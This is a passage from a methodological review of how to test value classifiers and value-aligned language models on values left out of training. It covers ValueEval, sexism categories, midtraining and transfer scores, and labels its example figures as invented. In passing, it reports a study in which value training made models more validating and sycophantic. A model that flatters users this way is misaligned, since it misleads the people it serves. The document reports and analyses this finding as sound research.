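where *R* is accuracy on the retained values and *U* is accuracy on the unseen ones. Suppose a classifier gets 70% right on retained values and 10% on held-out ones. The ordinary average is a respectable 40%, but the harmonic mean is 17.5%. If calibration changes the two figures to 60% and 35%, the harmonic mean rises to 44%. It stays low unless both scores are reasonable, so a model can't hide a failure on removed values behind good results on the others.

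Most value classifiers give a separate "yes" or "no" for each value instead of picking the highest-scoring one. Subtracting a constant γ from the retained values' scores then has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for the held-out value, so the researcher should set γ, like the cut-off, on a separate group of tuning values. The researcher can also avoid choosing γ by plotting *R* against *U* for every γ and reporting the area under the curve, as Chao and colleagues did.

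A harmonic mean of F1 scores should also be interpreted carefully, because always answering "yes" may give an F1 of 0.16 for one value and 0.02 for another. Researchers should publish both F1 scores alongside the mean.

### How many values the result covers

Researchers often train a model several times from different random starting points, or seeds, and report how much the score varies. This shows whether the same experiment would give the same result again, but not whether the result would hold for another value. A study that removes each of Schwartz's ten values in turn has ten data points for judging whether its results hold across values, even if it tests on thousands of sentences.

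Suppose training on the other nine values improves the held-out score by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across the ten values. The 95% interval for the average improvement is

0.05 ± 2.26 × 0.08 / √10,

or −0.01 to 0.11. Now suppose that the average varies by only 0.01 across five seeds. The interval over seeds is then 0.04 to 0.06, which looks convincing, but it answers the wrong question. Even the interval over values is probably too narrow, because neighbouring values aren't independent and any two of the ten training sets have most of their data in common.

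A cruder check is to count the values that improved. If training had no effect, at least eight of ten values would change in the same direction about 11% of the time, and at least nine would about 2% of the time. The five original moral foundations are too few for this check, because all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

For this reason, published comparisons can look clearer than they are. Chen and colleagues used ValueNet, a dataset of short social scenarios labelled with Schwartz's ten values, to compare a BERT trained on the dataset with two language models that they only prompted. One of the prompted models was the most accurate on seven values, and BERT was on the other three. If the two approaches were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The prompted approach also had an advantage because the better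 of its two models was counted for each value.

Per-value results also show how each value contributes to an average. On a ValueEval'23 test set of 80 New York Times arguments, Moosavi Monazzah and Eetemadi's RoBERTa had an F1 of 1.00 on interpersonal conformity. A baseline that always answers "yes" scored 0.03, which implies that only one argument had that label. The average over all values gives that one argument as much weight as dozens of arguments about security. A results table should therefore list the number of positive test examples beside each score.

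### A test on categories of sexism

Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values*, removed value categories from a classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on those categories. The categories come from a list of 19 kinds of sexism, such as pay gap, victim blaming and mansplaining. For each kind, they wrote a value under which a text of that kind counts as sexist and a counter-value under which it doesn't. For role stereotyping, the value is that men and women are equally capable of any role, and the counter-value is that biological differences make some roles more appropriate for women.

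The classifier receives one of these statements along with a text and answers "sexist", "non-sexist" or, if the statement has nothing to do with the text, "not applicable". Bang and colleagues used the large language model OPT-175B to generate about 200 training texts per category and fine-tuned three small models on them. The test texts were real accounts of sexism that people had labelled. Each appeared three times, once with its value, once with its counter-value and once with an unrelated statement, so the three answers were equally common.

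They then picked three categories at random, removed them from training and tested only on those. The table compares some of the results. Random guessing scored 33.5%, and the last column shows how much of each model's lead over that score remained.

| Model | Accuracy, all 19 categories in training | Accuracy on the three removed categories | Share of the lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
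| RoBERTa trained on generated texts (VA-RoBERTa) | 73.2% | 58.1% | 62% |
| BART trained on generated texts | 74.1% | 58.0% | 60% |
| ALBERT trained on generated texts | 70.1% | 55.2% | 59% |
| RoBERTa trained on hand-labelled examples only | 64.5% | 47.8% | 46% |
| RoBERTa trained on reworded hand-labelled examples | 61.5% | 40.1% | 24% |
| OPT-175B with examples in its prompt | 55.2% | 33.0% | None |

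The three models trained on generated texts held up best, and a classifier that keeps 62% of its lead on categories it never trained on looks promising. But the two accuracy columns come from different test sets. The first covers all 19 categories, and the second covers only three, which Bang and colleagues don't name. In the full test, BART scored above 90% on pay gap and on discrimination related to menstruation but much lower on internalised sexism. If the three randomly drawn categories were hard, their difficulty explains part of the drop in accuracy, and if they were easy, removing them from training did more damage than the table shows.

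The result for OPT-175B suggests that the difference may be large. Its accuracy fell by 22 points, more than VA-RoBERTa's, even though it was not fine-tuned. The three categories may have been harder, or OPT-175B may have lost information too, if the labelled examples in its prompt no longer covered those categories. Testing the model trained on all 19 categories on the same three would have settled this.

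There are also 969 ways to pick three categories out of 19, and the study appears to have tried only one. VA-RoBERTa's accuracy on the removed categories had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over five seeds, compared with 0.4 in the full test. The variation between seeds alone gives an interval of roughly 52% to 65%, before allowing for any variation between categories. The researchers also didn't control for related categories. The list contains pairs such as sexual assault and sexual harassment, tone policing and moral policing, and role stereotyping and attribute stereotyping. If only one of a pair was removed, the model had still trained on a very similar category.

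The more serious problem is that a model can get most of the answers right without reading the text. Every test text describes something its annotators considered sexist, so the right answer is "sexist" when a relevant statement is egalitarian and "non-sexist" when it isn't. A rule that uses only the statement and never outputs "not applicable" gets 66.7% of the cases right, which is better than any of the models did on the removed categories.

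Such a rule would be easy to learn and would also work on new categories. Nine of the 19 value statements say that something is "not acceptable" or "not allowed", and none of the counter-values do. Six of the counter-values say what women should do. A model could learn these phrases from sixteen categories and apply them to the other three without learning anything about victim blaming or the pay gap.

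Some of the models in the full test may have followed this rule. It would get a weighted F1 (an average that weights each answer by how common it is) of about 53%, well below its accuracy, because it never gives one of the three answers. RoBERTa trained only on hand-labelled examples shows a similar gap, with an accuracy of 64.5% and a weighted F1 of 55.2%. VA-RoBERTa's scores on the removed categories were closer, with an accuracy of 58.1% and a weighted F1 of 56.6%, so it must have used all three answers.

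A model has to compare a statement with the text to recognise when the statement doesn't apply, but it may only need to check that both are about the same topic, such as salaries. In principle, it could solve the whole task using the statement's tone and the text's topic, without judging whether the text is sexist. Adding harmless texts on the same topics would prevent this. Without them, the study is good evidence that a small model can apply new value statements somewhat better than chance, but weak evidence that it understands new values.

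### Moving from moral foundations to Schwartz's values

Chen and colleagues applied their moral foundations method to Schwartz's values and, in one test, reached an accuracy of 0.87 on part of ValEval, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024 with a classifier called CLAVE. Each ValEval item pairs a text with a value, and the task is to decide whether the text supports the value, opposes it or is unrelated to it.

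The Schwartz half of ValEval has 1,000 original examples, 800 reworded ones and 400 "generalisation" examples adapted from a different source. All three parts use the same ten values. CLAVE combines a large prompted model with a small one trained on the original examples, so its training covered all ten values, and the generalisation part tests it only on new texts. CLAVE and a fine-tuned Mistral model did best on the original and reworded examples, but CLAVE did worse than Chen and colleagues' prompt on the generalisation examples.

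The values were new to Chen and colleagues' method only in a limited sense. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which both scored 0.87, had no training on either taxonomy beyond what their developers gave them. Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt a great deal between taxonomies. For moral foundations, they listed five names and asked whether the text involves each one. For ValEval, they defined all ten of Schwartz's values and asked whether a person who holds each value would do or say what the text describes. They mainly carried over the practice of asking about every category in a single request. The result is a useful finding about prompts, but as in their test on liberty, they did not train the models on retained values.

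The score of 0.87 also can't be compared directly with other scores. On the moral foundations half of ValEval, the same method with GPT-4o-mini reached an accuracy of 0.91 on reworded texts and 0.60 on texts from a new source. The 0.60 is much lower than the 0.87 on new texts for the new taxonomy, even though the method was developed on moral foundations. The simplest explanation is that one set of texts is harder than the other or has a different mix of answers. If 80% of the texts in a test set were unrelated to the value in question, a system that labeled every text unrelated would have an accuracy of 0.80.

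On the 503 arguments that Senthilkumar and colleagues used, the same method scored 0.44 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with their earlier 0.30 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Part of the difference comes from how the two groups calculated the score. Chen and colleagues averaged precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) over all values and then combined the two averages, while Senthilkumar and colleagues averaged the F1 scores. By the first formula, GPT-3.5-turbo would get about 0.33. The remaining 0.11 could come from the newer model, the definitions in the prompt, or the instruction to be selective that Senthilkumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo.

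Both models are several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher. But with a prompt alone, the score would still measure what a model learned in pretraining.

### Zero-shot systems at ValueEval'23

Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, the competition's website, defines the task as deciding whether a given argument draws on a given value category. A system that takes both the argument and the category as input could in principle handle a category it has never trained on. But the training data covered all twenty categories, so the competition did not test this, even for systems their developers describe as zero-shot.

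SuperASKE was trained on labels for all twenty values, although Ferrara and colleagues present it as an application of zero-shot learning. One of its components works without labels in its original form, but for the competition they trained the system's text model on pairs of arguments and value descriptions, with a target similarity of 1 if the annotators had assigned the value and 0 if they hadn't. They then used labelled arguments to build a separate classifier for each value. Its scores were near the competition median for most values, but only the test arguments were new to it, so the scores don't measure how well it would classify a value removed from training.

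Moosavi Monazzah and Eetemadi ran a true zero-shot baseline using BART, an entailment model of the kind described earlier, without any value labels. Its F1 over all values was 0.13, half the score from always answering "yes". The table shows five of the twenty values in the order of the published list.

| Value | Always "yes" | Entailment model without training | RoBERTa trained on all values |
|---|---|---|---|
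| Self-direction: action | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Achievement | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Security: personal | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Universalism: nature | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

These results look wrong. Universalism: nature is one of the easiest values for trained systems. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that this is because it has its own vocabulary, with words such as "whaling" and "zoos". An entailment model should connect such words with nature, but the one tested scored 0.00 on this value. It also scored 0.00 on the other three universalism values and on dependability, on all three test sets. These are the last five values in the list, and scores tend to fall down the list. An error in matching the model's scores to the values would produce this pattern. This explanation is only a guess, but the score of 0.13 is doubtful evidence that entailment models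 can't recognise unfamiliar values. Yin and colleagues' results on emotions are probably a better guide.

### What value definitions contribute

Several teams in the competition gave their systems descriptions of the values. Tsunokake, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Hitachi at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, tried various ways of formulating the task and concluded that such descriptions are important. Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, added annotation instructions and survey items during training because they hypothesised that subjective concepts like values need precise definitions. If definitions help with values that have plenty of labelled examples, they may matter even more for a value that has none, but this is an inference, since the training data for both teams covered every value.

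Moosavi Monazzah and Eetemadi's use of definitions is the easiest to adapt to a removed value. They turned the competition's value descriptions into 218 short training examples, about eleven per value. One, labeled societal security, gives "resulting in a stronger state" as an example of having a safe country. They added these examples to the training set up to ten times, which raised RoBERTa's F1 from 0.43 to 0.45 on the main test set and from 0.21 to 0.28 on the New York Times arguments. The second gain is much less certain than it looks, because a single argument in that set can change the score of a whole category.

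A researcher could remove every labelled argument about security from the training data and keep only the dozen or so sentences that define it, labelled as security. A classifier with one fixed output per value normally can't be tested on a removed value, but these sentences would give it examples for training its security output. A report should describe this as a test of learning a value from its definition, because the definition has become labelled training data. The classifier might learn to recognise the unusual format of these sentences instead of their content. To check for that, the researcher could train the security output on the definition of another value, such as hedonism, and see whether its score on arguments about security drops.

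## Testing aligners on values left out of alignment training

Several research groups now train language models on documents that describe how a model should behave, so an aligner can also learn about a held-out value, such as security, from a description of it. Whether security still counts as held out depends on what the documents contain. It also matters whether the researcher tells the model to follow that value during the test or only observes whether its behaviour shifts.

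### Following a value that training left out

A language model can follow an instruction about security to some extent without any alignment training on that value. Chen and Shen (2026) measured this in *Value Alignment Tax*. They gave four models a prompt that defined one of Schwartz's values and included two, four or eight example decisions that consistently favoured or disfavoured it. The models then rated how strongly they endorsed actions in everyday scenes, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

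The prompt in favour of security raised the security score by between 0.02 and 0.24, depending on the model and the number of examples. In some models, prompts against hedonism moved the score much further in the intended direction, by up to 0.83 in Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. In GPT-4o-mini, the prompt against stimulation moved the score in the wrong direction by 0.11 to 0.18. Adding examples did not reliably help.

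These differences make a fixed pass mark useless, so this test also needs the before-and-after comparison. The gains on security may be small because the models already favoured it, leaving little for any aligner to add. A researcher should also check the untrained model's score without any instruction, and choose a held-out value on which that score is not already high.

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test of this kind. MetaAligner is a separate model that rewrites another model's answer to better meet the objectives described in a prompt. The researchers trained it on objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They then described objectives it had not been trained on, including factual accuracy, readability and fairness, and found that it could improve answers on these as well.

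This test was lenient by the standards for removing categories. Factual accuracy counted as unseen even though honesty and truthfulness stayed in training, which is like holding out societal security while keeping personal security. Readability is a quality of style that nearly any rewriting might improve. Fairness is the closest of the three to a value in the taxonomies discussed here, so its result is the most relevant to them. The test did show that an aligner can be conditioned on a value, so a researcher can swap in a new objective without retraining.

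### Values described but not demonstrated

More recent work separates describing a value from demonstrating it. It uses midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model that follows a specification, a written list of rules for its behaviour. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), this was meant to help models generalise from a single rule to the whole specification. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) also trained models on documents describing the desired principles, so that later alignment training would generalise better.

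Suppose the documents describe all of Schwartz's values, including security, but the later examples demonstrate only the other values. The model has been trained on text explaining what security means and why an assistant might put it first, but no example has trained it to favor one answer over another on a question about security, such as whether a town should install cameras. It also may not have learned how much privacy to give up for a given gain in safety, since a description rarely settles such trade-offs.

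Even this behaviour may have appeared in training. A document about a model that follows its specification can easily include a passage in which a user asks about cameras and the assistant recommends them, which demonstrates the behaviour in the third person. A researcher who wants the behaviour to be new should limit the documents to definitions and reasons, and check that they contain no worked examples.

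Four training runs can show what the description and the demonstrations each contribute. The invented figures below are the share of answers that put security first when the model is told to.

| | Documents omit security | Documents describe security |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 40% | 52% |
| Demonstrations of the other values | 45% | 63% |

Describing security in the documents adds 12 percentage points. Demonstrating the other values adds 5 points if the documents omit security and 11 if they describe it. Only the 5-point gain is evidence of transfer to a value absent from this training. The 11-point gain supports a narrower claim, that demonstrations of some values help a model act on descriptions of others. The narrower claim is the useful one for a company that writes down all its principles but has examples for only some.

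Cho and colleagues' paper is subtitled *Content Presence Drives Alignment Gains*. If that also holds for individual values, describing a value in the documents would account for most of the improvement, and alignment with a value missing from them would improve little. Both sets of documents should be equally long, so that the amount of training doesn't affect the comparison.

### Training on one value and measuring the others

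Liu and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence on values that a model was neither trained on nor told to follow. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how the models' behaviour changed on the others.

The researchers took their 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The values describe an assistant's conduct, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, or helping with legal but risky choices that mainly affect the user. The researchers started with 211 principles, dropped those that they could not test in a single exchange or whose opposite a model would refuse to produce, and then removed near-duplicates. The results therefore don't cover the strictest prohibitions, such as those on helping to build weapons.

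They trained four open models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less so. For DPO, they collected 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values and left out the other 17 because public datasets had too few suitable pairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. For SFT, they generated 5,000 answers per value with a model told to put that value above everything else. The main comparison uses the same 49 values for both methods, giving 392 trained models.

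Before DPO, the models had to learn to follow instructions, and ordinary instruction data expresses many values. The researchers therefore had a language model check about 50,000 instruction examples and kept 19,748 that it judged irrelevant to all 66 values. This is a good precaution for any test of held-out values, because otherwise a model may learn about a held-out value, such as security, before the experiment begins.

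The test consists of 11,188 scenarios, each of which sets two values against each other by offering two actions. A trained model answers a user in the scenario, and a language model scores how well the answer fits each value. A value's alignment score, *a*, is its average over all the scenarios that involve it, about 340 per value. If *a* is the score before training and *a*′ the score after it, the transfer score is

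*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

A rise from 40% to 55% is 15 of a possible 60 points, so *G* is 0.25. A fall from 40% to 30% is 10 of a possible 40 points, so *G* is −0.25. A score of 1 means the model now always follows the value, and −1 means it never does.

The formula keeps scores between −1 and 1, but it makes averages hard to interpret. Suppose a value starts at 90%. A chance rise to 92% counts as 0.20, and a chance fall to 88% counts as −0.02. The two average 0.09, although the value has not moved on average. Values that start below 50% have the opposite bias. Plain differences are better for averaging. Liu and colleagues found that they rank the pairs of values almost identically to the formula, with a correlation of 0.97, so the bias has little effect on their rankings.

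Training moved the models towards the intended value by an average of 0.26 to 0.42 across the eight combinations of model and method. Values left out of training also moved a good deal. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on the others, or 17 and 10 percentage points. The figures for the other values appear to average the size of the changes and ignore their direction, because the 0.18 rises to 0.38 under a formula that exaggerates falls. They therefore don't show whether those values mostly rose or fell.

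The scores for all the values could hardly rise together, because each scenario is a choice between two values and an answer that favours one counts against the other. If the judge's two scores for an answer add up to 1, the average over all scenarios is 50% regardless of training. This behavioural test therefore has the same centring problem, since a value's score can rise either because the model has come to favour that value or because it now favours the competing values less.

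The design is also the reverse of holding out a single value, because the model trains on one value and 65 are left out. When a researcher holds out security, the model trains on all the other values at once. The single-value results predict the effect of that training only if the effects of each value are additive. Training on tradition might raise security by 5 points and training on self-direction might lower it by 5, but nobody has shown that training on both leaves it unchanged.

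### Predicting which values will move

Liu and colleagues then asked whether they could predict these effects before training. One method uses a sentence model to turn each value's description into a vector, then measures how similar the vectors are. Across pairs of values, this similarity was almost unrelated to the transfer score (rank correlation 0.05).

The best methods use the model's internal activations. The untrained model writes up to 1,000 answers that support a value and as many that oppose it. The difference between its average activations for the two sets gives a vector for the value, and the researchers again measured how similar the vectors were. The highest correlation was 0.45. Part of the advantage comes from using answers, since the sentence model also did substantially better when it compared answers instead of descriptions.

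A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. No measure of similarity could have reached 1, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while transfer differs by direction. For example, training on tradition may raise security by more than training on security raises tradition. To find the highest correlation a similarity measure could reach, the researchers averaged the two directions for each pair and correlated the averages with the original scores, which gave 0.89. A method that predicted each direction separately could exceed this limit.

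If each value had its own tendency to rise or fall after training, regardless of which value the model trained on, the ceiling would be about 0.7. The actual ceiling is higher, so these tendencies can't fully explain the scores.

Given the 0.05, removing the Schwartz values whose definitions sound closest to security may leave in training the values that shift a model's behaviour on security the most. The result doesn't prove that definitions are useless, though. Liu and colleagues had removed near-duplicate values and rewritten the rest as phrases of 10 to 25 words in a uniform style, which left fewer differences in wording for a sentence model to detect. A psychologist comparing the same definitions could also draw on Schwartz's theory, which a sentence model doesn't use.

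They also took three ways of sorting values into groups and checked whether training on values in the same group had similar effects. They scored each grouping by how many standard deviations it was above random groups of the same sizes.

| Grouping | Basis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ValueMap | Similar activations | 2.61 |
| LitmusValues | Categories grounded in theories of human values, including Schwartz's | 1.62 |
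| Values in the Wild | Similar descriptions | 0.95 |

Groups based on theories of human values did better than groups based on descriptions, but random groups would reach a score of 1.62 about one time in twenty. So the theories probably give some information about which values will change together, but less than the model's activations do.

Prediction is useful with 66 values because there are far too many combinations to train, but with ten a researcher can measure the effects directly. To hold out security, the researcher can train the model on each of the other nine values alone, measure how much each one changes the model's security score, and remove the values with the largest effects in either direction. This uses labelled tests of security to choose the split, so the final score should come from different scenarios.

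### Shifts among Schwartz's values

Chen and Shen come closest to such a measurement for Schwartz's taxonomy. Their dataset has 264 scenes from twelve countries. Schwartz's ten values contain 56 narrower ones, and each scene has two actions for every narrower value, one that expresses it and one that suppresses it. That makes 29,568 items, with 20,566 for training and 9,002 for testing.

The study splits the data by scene, so no test scene appears in training. The training items are also sorted by value, so a model can be trained on security alone and tested on all ten values. Each training run therefore leaves out nine values, but the study doesn't use them to test whether a model can generalise to a removed category. It treats changes in those nine values as a side effect, which it calls a tax.

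Other tests could also pair actions to control for a model's general tendency to agree. If training strengthens this tendency, the model's ratings rise for both the action that expresses security and the one that suppresses it. The first rating counts in favour of security and the second against it, so the two increases cancel. Pairing does not control for a shift towards kind or cautious answers, which could favour one action over the other.

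Their most useful measure for a held-out value is the gain-normalised deviation, which divides a value's average shift by the size of the gain in the trained value. If training raises security by 0.20 and tradition by 0.05, the deviation for tradition is 0.25. The measure is unreliable when the gain is small. With a gain of 0.02, the same 0.05 shift would give a deviation of 2.5. The main tables omit these deviations and report the gains along with a measure of how values move together.

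That measure starts from how much each value shifts in each test scene. The researchers correlate the shifts for every pair of values across scenes and collect the results in a ten-by-ten table, *R*. The summary score is

nVAT = √(Σ *R*ᵤᵥ²) / √10,

where the sum runs over all the entries. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten entries on the diagonal alone add up to 10, and the score can't be lower than 1. Yet the reported scores lie between 0.09 and 0.16. Chen and Shen print the same formula in the published conference version. A caption says that the heat maps omit the diagonal, and the researchers almost certainly left it out of the score as well, though they don't say so.

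Without the diagonal, 90 entries remain, and the score is three times the typical correlation between two values, so a score of 0.12 means a typical correlation of 0.04. The study doesn't report what the score would be if the values moved independently. If the samples are scenes, as the definition implies, the test set has about 79 of them. Two unrelated series of 79 numbers typically correlate at about 0.11 by chance, which would give a score of roughly 0.34. The reported scores are well below that, which suggests another difference between the formula and the calculation. If the calculation divided by 10 instead of √10, unrelated shifts would score about 0.11, in the middle of the reported range.

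Chen and Shen conclude that values move together in a structured way. Conformity, tradition and security often have the strongest links to other values, and strongly linked values tend to lie together on Schwartz's circle. This would fit the theory, since the three are neighbours, but the evidence is weak without a comparison with chance. Recalculating the score on random subsets of scenes changed it by only 0.01 or 0.02, but a score produced by chance could be equally stable. Shuffling the scenes separately for each value and recalculating the score many times would show whether chance could produce such a score.

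The score would also miss the simplest kind of transfer. If training on tradition raised security by exactly 0.10 in every scene, the shifts in security would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything. The correlations measure whether values respond to the same scenes, but testing a held-out value requires measuring its average change.

The training runs on security show why the trained value should be checked first. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained to favour security, but its security score fell by 0.15 on average with DPO and 0.12 with SFT. If its tradition score had risen in those runs, the rise could hardly have come from transferring something the model had learned about security.

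### Why a shift is not yet transfer

Suppose a model trained on tradition now recommends the cameras more often. It may have learned something about tradition that also applies to security. The training examples may also have rewarded security directly, any alignment training might have had the same effect, or the model may have stopped supporting the values that compete with security.

Training data for one value nearly always contains others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models on fifteen values, one at a time. They had a language model list the values in each answer of existing preference data, and kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. Two stronger models checked the preferred answers for all fifteen values and found about five of them in each answer.

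The trained models also expressed related values more often. For instance, training on creativity increased expressions of innovation, and training on justice increased expressions of fairness. Real transfer between related values could explain these results, but so could answers about justice that mention fairness. The labelling could also explain them, because the researchers used the same method to label the training data and the trained models' answers. If the labelling model tends to find both values in the same sentences, the measured rates of both will rise together.

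The figure of five values per answer overstates the problem, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. As with pairs ranked by a judge model, the size of the problem depends on how much more often the preferred answers express fairness than the rejected ones do.

Liu and colleagues put each preference pair into the training set of only one value, but many pairs probably qualify for several. A pair qualifies for a value if a judge holding that value would clearly prefer one of the answers. The researchers don't report how many pairs qualify for more than one value, but they could find out, since their labelling model scored every pair for every value. They could also use those scores to calculate how much each training set favours each of the other values. If these results predicted the transfer scores better than activations do, mixed training data would be the most likely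 explanation.

Two of their results bear indirectly on whether stray values in the training pairs cause the transfer. Transfer scores had an average correlation of about 0.9 between models trained by the same method, whether DPO or SFT, but only 0.65 between DPO and SFT models. The two methods used different training data, so the pattern of transfer depends on the data or the method, and not only on how the values are related. However, vectors computed from the actual DPO pairs predicted the effects of DPO only slightly better than vectors from general examples of each value, and the difference was not significant. One would expect a larger improvement if stray values in the pairs were the main cause.

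The second possible cause is a general shift in the model's behavior, and the evidence for it is stronger. Arora and colleagues found that training on any of their fifteen values made the models use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic. Those values include honesty, privacy, deception and violence, which have little in common, so the effect can't be due to what any one of them means. A held-out value that fits a warm tone, such as benevolence, could rise for the same reason.

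Part of such a shift might come from the preference data, because people and models tend to prefer agreeable answers. Arora and colleagues happened to limit this effect by swapping the labels when only the rejected answer expressed the target value, then training the model to prefer that answer. They did this in 53% of the pairs for empathy, so a preference for better-liked answers should roughly cancel out in that data. The models still became more validating, which suggests another cause, perhaps the kinds of conversation in the data or DPO itself.

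Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, fine-tuned models on Schwartz's values, such as benevolence and achievement. The models became more prone to harmful behaviour than models without fine-tuning, but on standard safety tests their risks were only slightly higher than those of models fine-tuned on other data. Much of the increase on those tests may therefore come from fine-tuning itself. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on positive values made models safer. They used DPO on conversations, whereas Choi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so the opposite results are another sign that the method can matter as much as the value.

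When a scenario trades one value off against another, a model's score on a held-out value can also rise without the model having learned anything about that value. Suppose security is held out, and training on conformity makes the model give less weight to self-direction. The model then chooses security more often in scenarios that set it against self-direction. A researcher can detect this by breaking the results down by competing value, as in this invented example.

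| Competing value | Scenarios | Security wins before training | Security wins after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| All others | 80 | 32 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 50 |

Overall, security rises from 40% to 50%, for a transfer score of 0.17. When scenarios involving self-direction are excluded, it rises only from 40% to 41%, for a score of 0.02, so nearly all of the apparent transfer is a loss for self-direction. Liu and colleagues have only five or six scenarios for each pair of values, which is too few for this comparison, but a researcher could group the competing values by whether they oppose the trained value.

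### Subtracting the average effect of training

Because a general shift follows training on any value, a researcher can estimate it from the other training runs. Let Δ(*v*, *w*) be the change in value *w*, in percentage points, after training on value *v*. The corrected effect is

Δ(*v*, *w*) − the average of Δ(*u*, *w*) over all other trained values *u*,

leaving out training on *w* itself. The table gives invented changes in two values that none of the four runs trained on.

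| Trained on | Change in security | Change in benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +12 | +11 |
| Conformity | +10 | +10 |
| Achievement | +4 | +11 |
| Stimulation | +1 | +12 |

Training on tradition has a corrected effect of 7 points on security and 0 on benevolence, although the uncorrected gains are about equal. The correction subtracts the average gain from the other three runs, which is 5 points for security and 11 for benevolence. Training on tradition therefore raises security more than training in general does, while the models seem to become more benevolent whatever they train on.

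Both changes in a corrected effect are measured from the same untrained model, so that model's score cancels out, which also reduces the noise a little. The comparison is then between models that have all had alignment training. With 340 scenarios per value and three other runs to average, the margin of error on a corrected effect is about 6 points, so the 7 points for security would only just count as evidence.

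The average should not include the run being corrected. With four runs, including it would shrink every corrected effect by a quarter, though with 49 runs the difference would be negligible. The choice of the other runs matters more. Conformity is a neighbour of security, so part of its 10 points may be real transfer, and subtracting that part makes tradition look less helpful than it is. Without conformity in the average, tradition's corrected effect would be 9.5. Training on values opposed to security may lower security, which would lower the average and make every other value look more helpful. A researcher should therefore use runs from all around the circle and report how much the result changes when the closest values are left out.

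Training on data without values avoids this choice. In Liu and colleagues' preference data, 59,233 pairs were not clearly relevant to any of the 66 values, enough for fourteen control sets of 4,000 pairs. Training a model on such a set would show how DPO affects security when the examples favour no particular value. But pairs without values may also differ in topic, so both corrections are worth running.

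Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences between the measured values when they compared the three groupings, but they don't mention doing so for the correlation of 0.45. That correlation may therefore partly reflect values that resemble most others and also rise after most kinds of training. Such values would make similarity look predictive even if no particular pair of values were specially connected.

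Some training runs can also change the model more than others. The training sets that Arora and colleagues used range from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, so training on empathy could have a larger effect on all values just because it uses more data. Using equal numbers of pairs, as Liu and colleagues did, removes most of this problem. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can compare versions of the models saved during training that have improved equally on their trained values.

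The correction doesn't rule out the other two explanations. If the tradition data contains more appeals to safety than the rest of the data, the effect on security is specific to the tradition run, and subtracting the average won't remove it. The same is true if training on tradition weakens self-direction more than other training does. Even with a corrected effect of 7 points, evaluators therefore still need to check the training pairs for security content and break the results down by competing value.

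## Checking whether a good score is transfer or leakage

A model that scores well on security without training on it may have learned a general skill. It may also be borrowing, which means using what it learned about a related value such as conformity to rules. Or it may be relying on what it learned about the word "security" in pretraining. Six control experiments help separate these explanations.

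| Control | Result that transfer predicts | Result that borrowing or leakage predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Plot each value's gain against its closeness to the retained values | Distant values gain nearly as much as close ones | Distant values gain almost nothing |
| Remove the closest retained value and retrain | The score falls about as much as after removing an unrelated value of the same size | The score falls much more |
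| Test on texts that express security or its neighbour, but not both | The model flags the security texts | The model flags the neighbour's texts |
| Alter the definition | Answers change to fit the new definition | Answers stay the same |
| Rename the value, or invent a new one | The score holds up | The score falls towards guessing |
| Compare with the untuned model | The tuned model does clearly better | Both do about equally well |

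None of these detects leaks through tuning decisions, such as the choice of cut-off.

### Plotting gains against closeness

The researcher holds out each value in turn and plots its gain over the untuned model against its closeness to the retained values. Gains work better than raw scores because frequent values tend to score higher. The researcher can measure closeness with the AUC of the best proxy, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect match.

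Suppose security has a closeness of 0.5 and a gain of 0.11. Either of these lines would pass through that point:

gain = 0.01 + 0.20 × closeness

gain = 0.08 + 0.06 × closeness

On the steeper line, a value unrelated to all the retained ones would gain only 0.01, so nearly all of the gain on security depends on the related values kept in training. On the flatter line, an unrelated value would still gain 0.08. A steep line doesn't rule out a general skill, though, because such a skill may also work better on values that resemble the ones in training.

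Results from image recognition are mixed on whether accuracy falls as unseen classes get further from the training classes. *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) covers 20,345 object classes absent from training. Accuracy was highest for classes two steps from a training class in a concept hierarchy, lower for those three steps away and lowest for the rest. But these groups also grew from 1,509 classes to 12,667, and accuracy tends to fall as the number of unseen classes rises, so distance may not be the only cause. *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) reports a correlation of just −0.02 between accuracy and distance to the nearest training class, so accuracy does not always fall steeply with distance.

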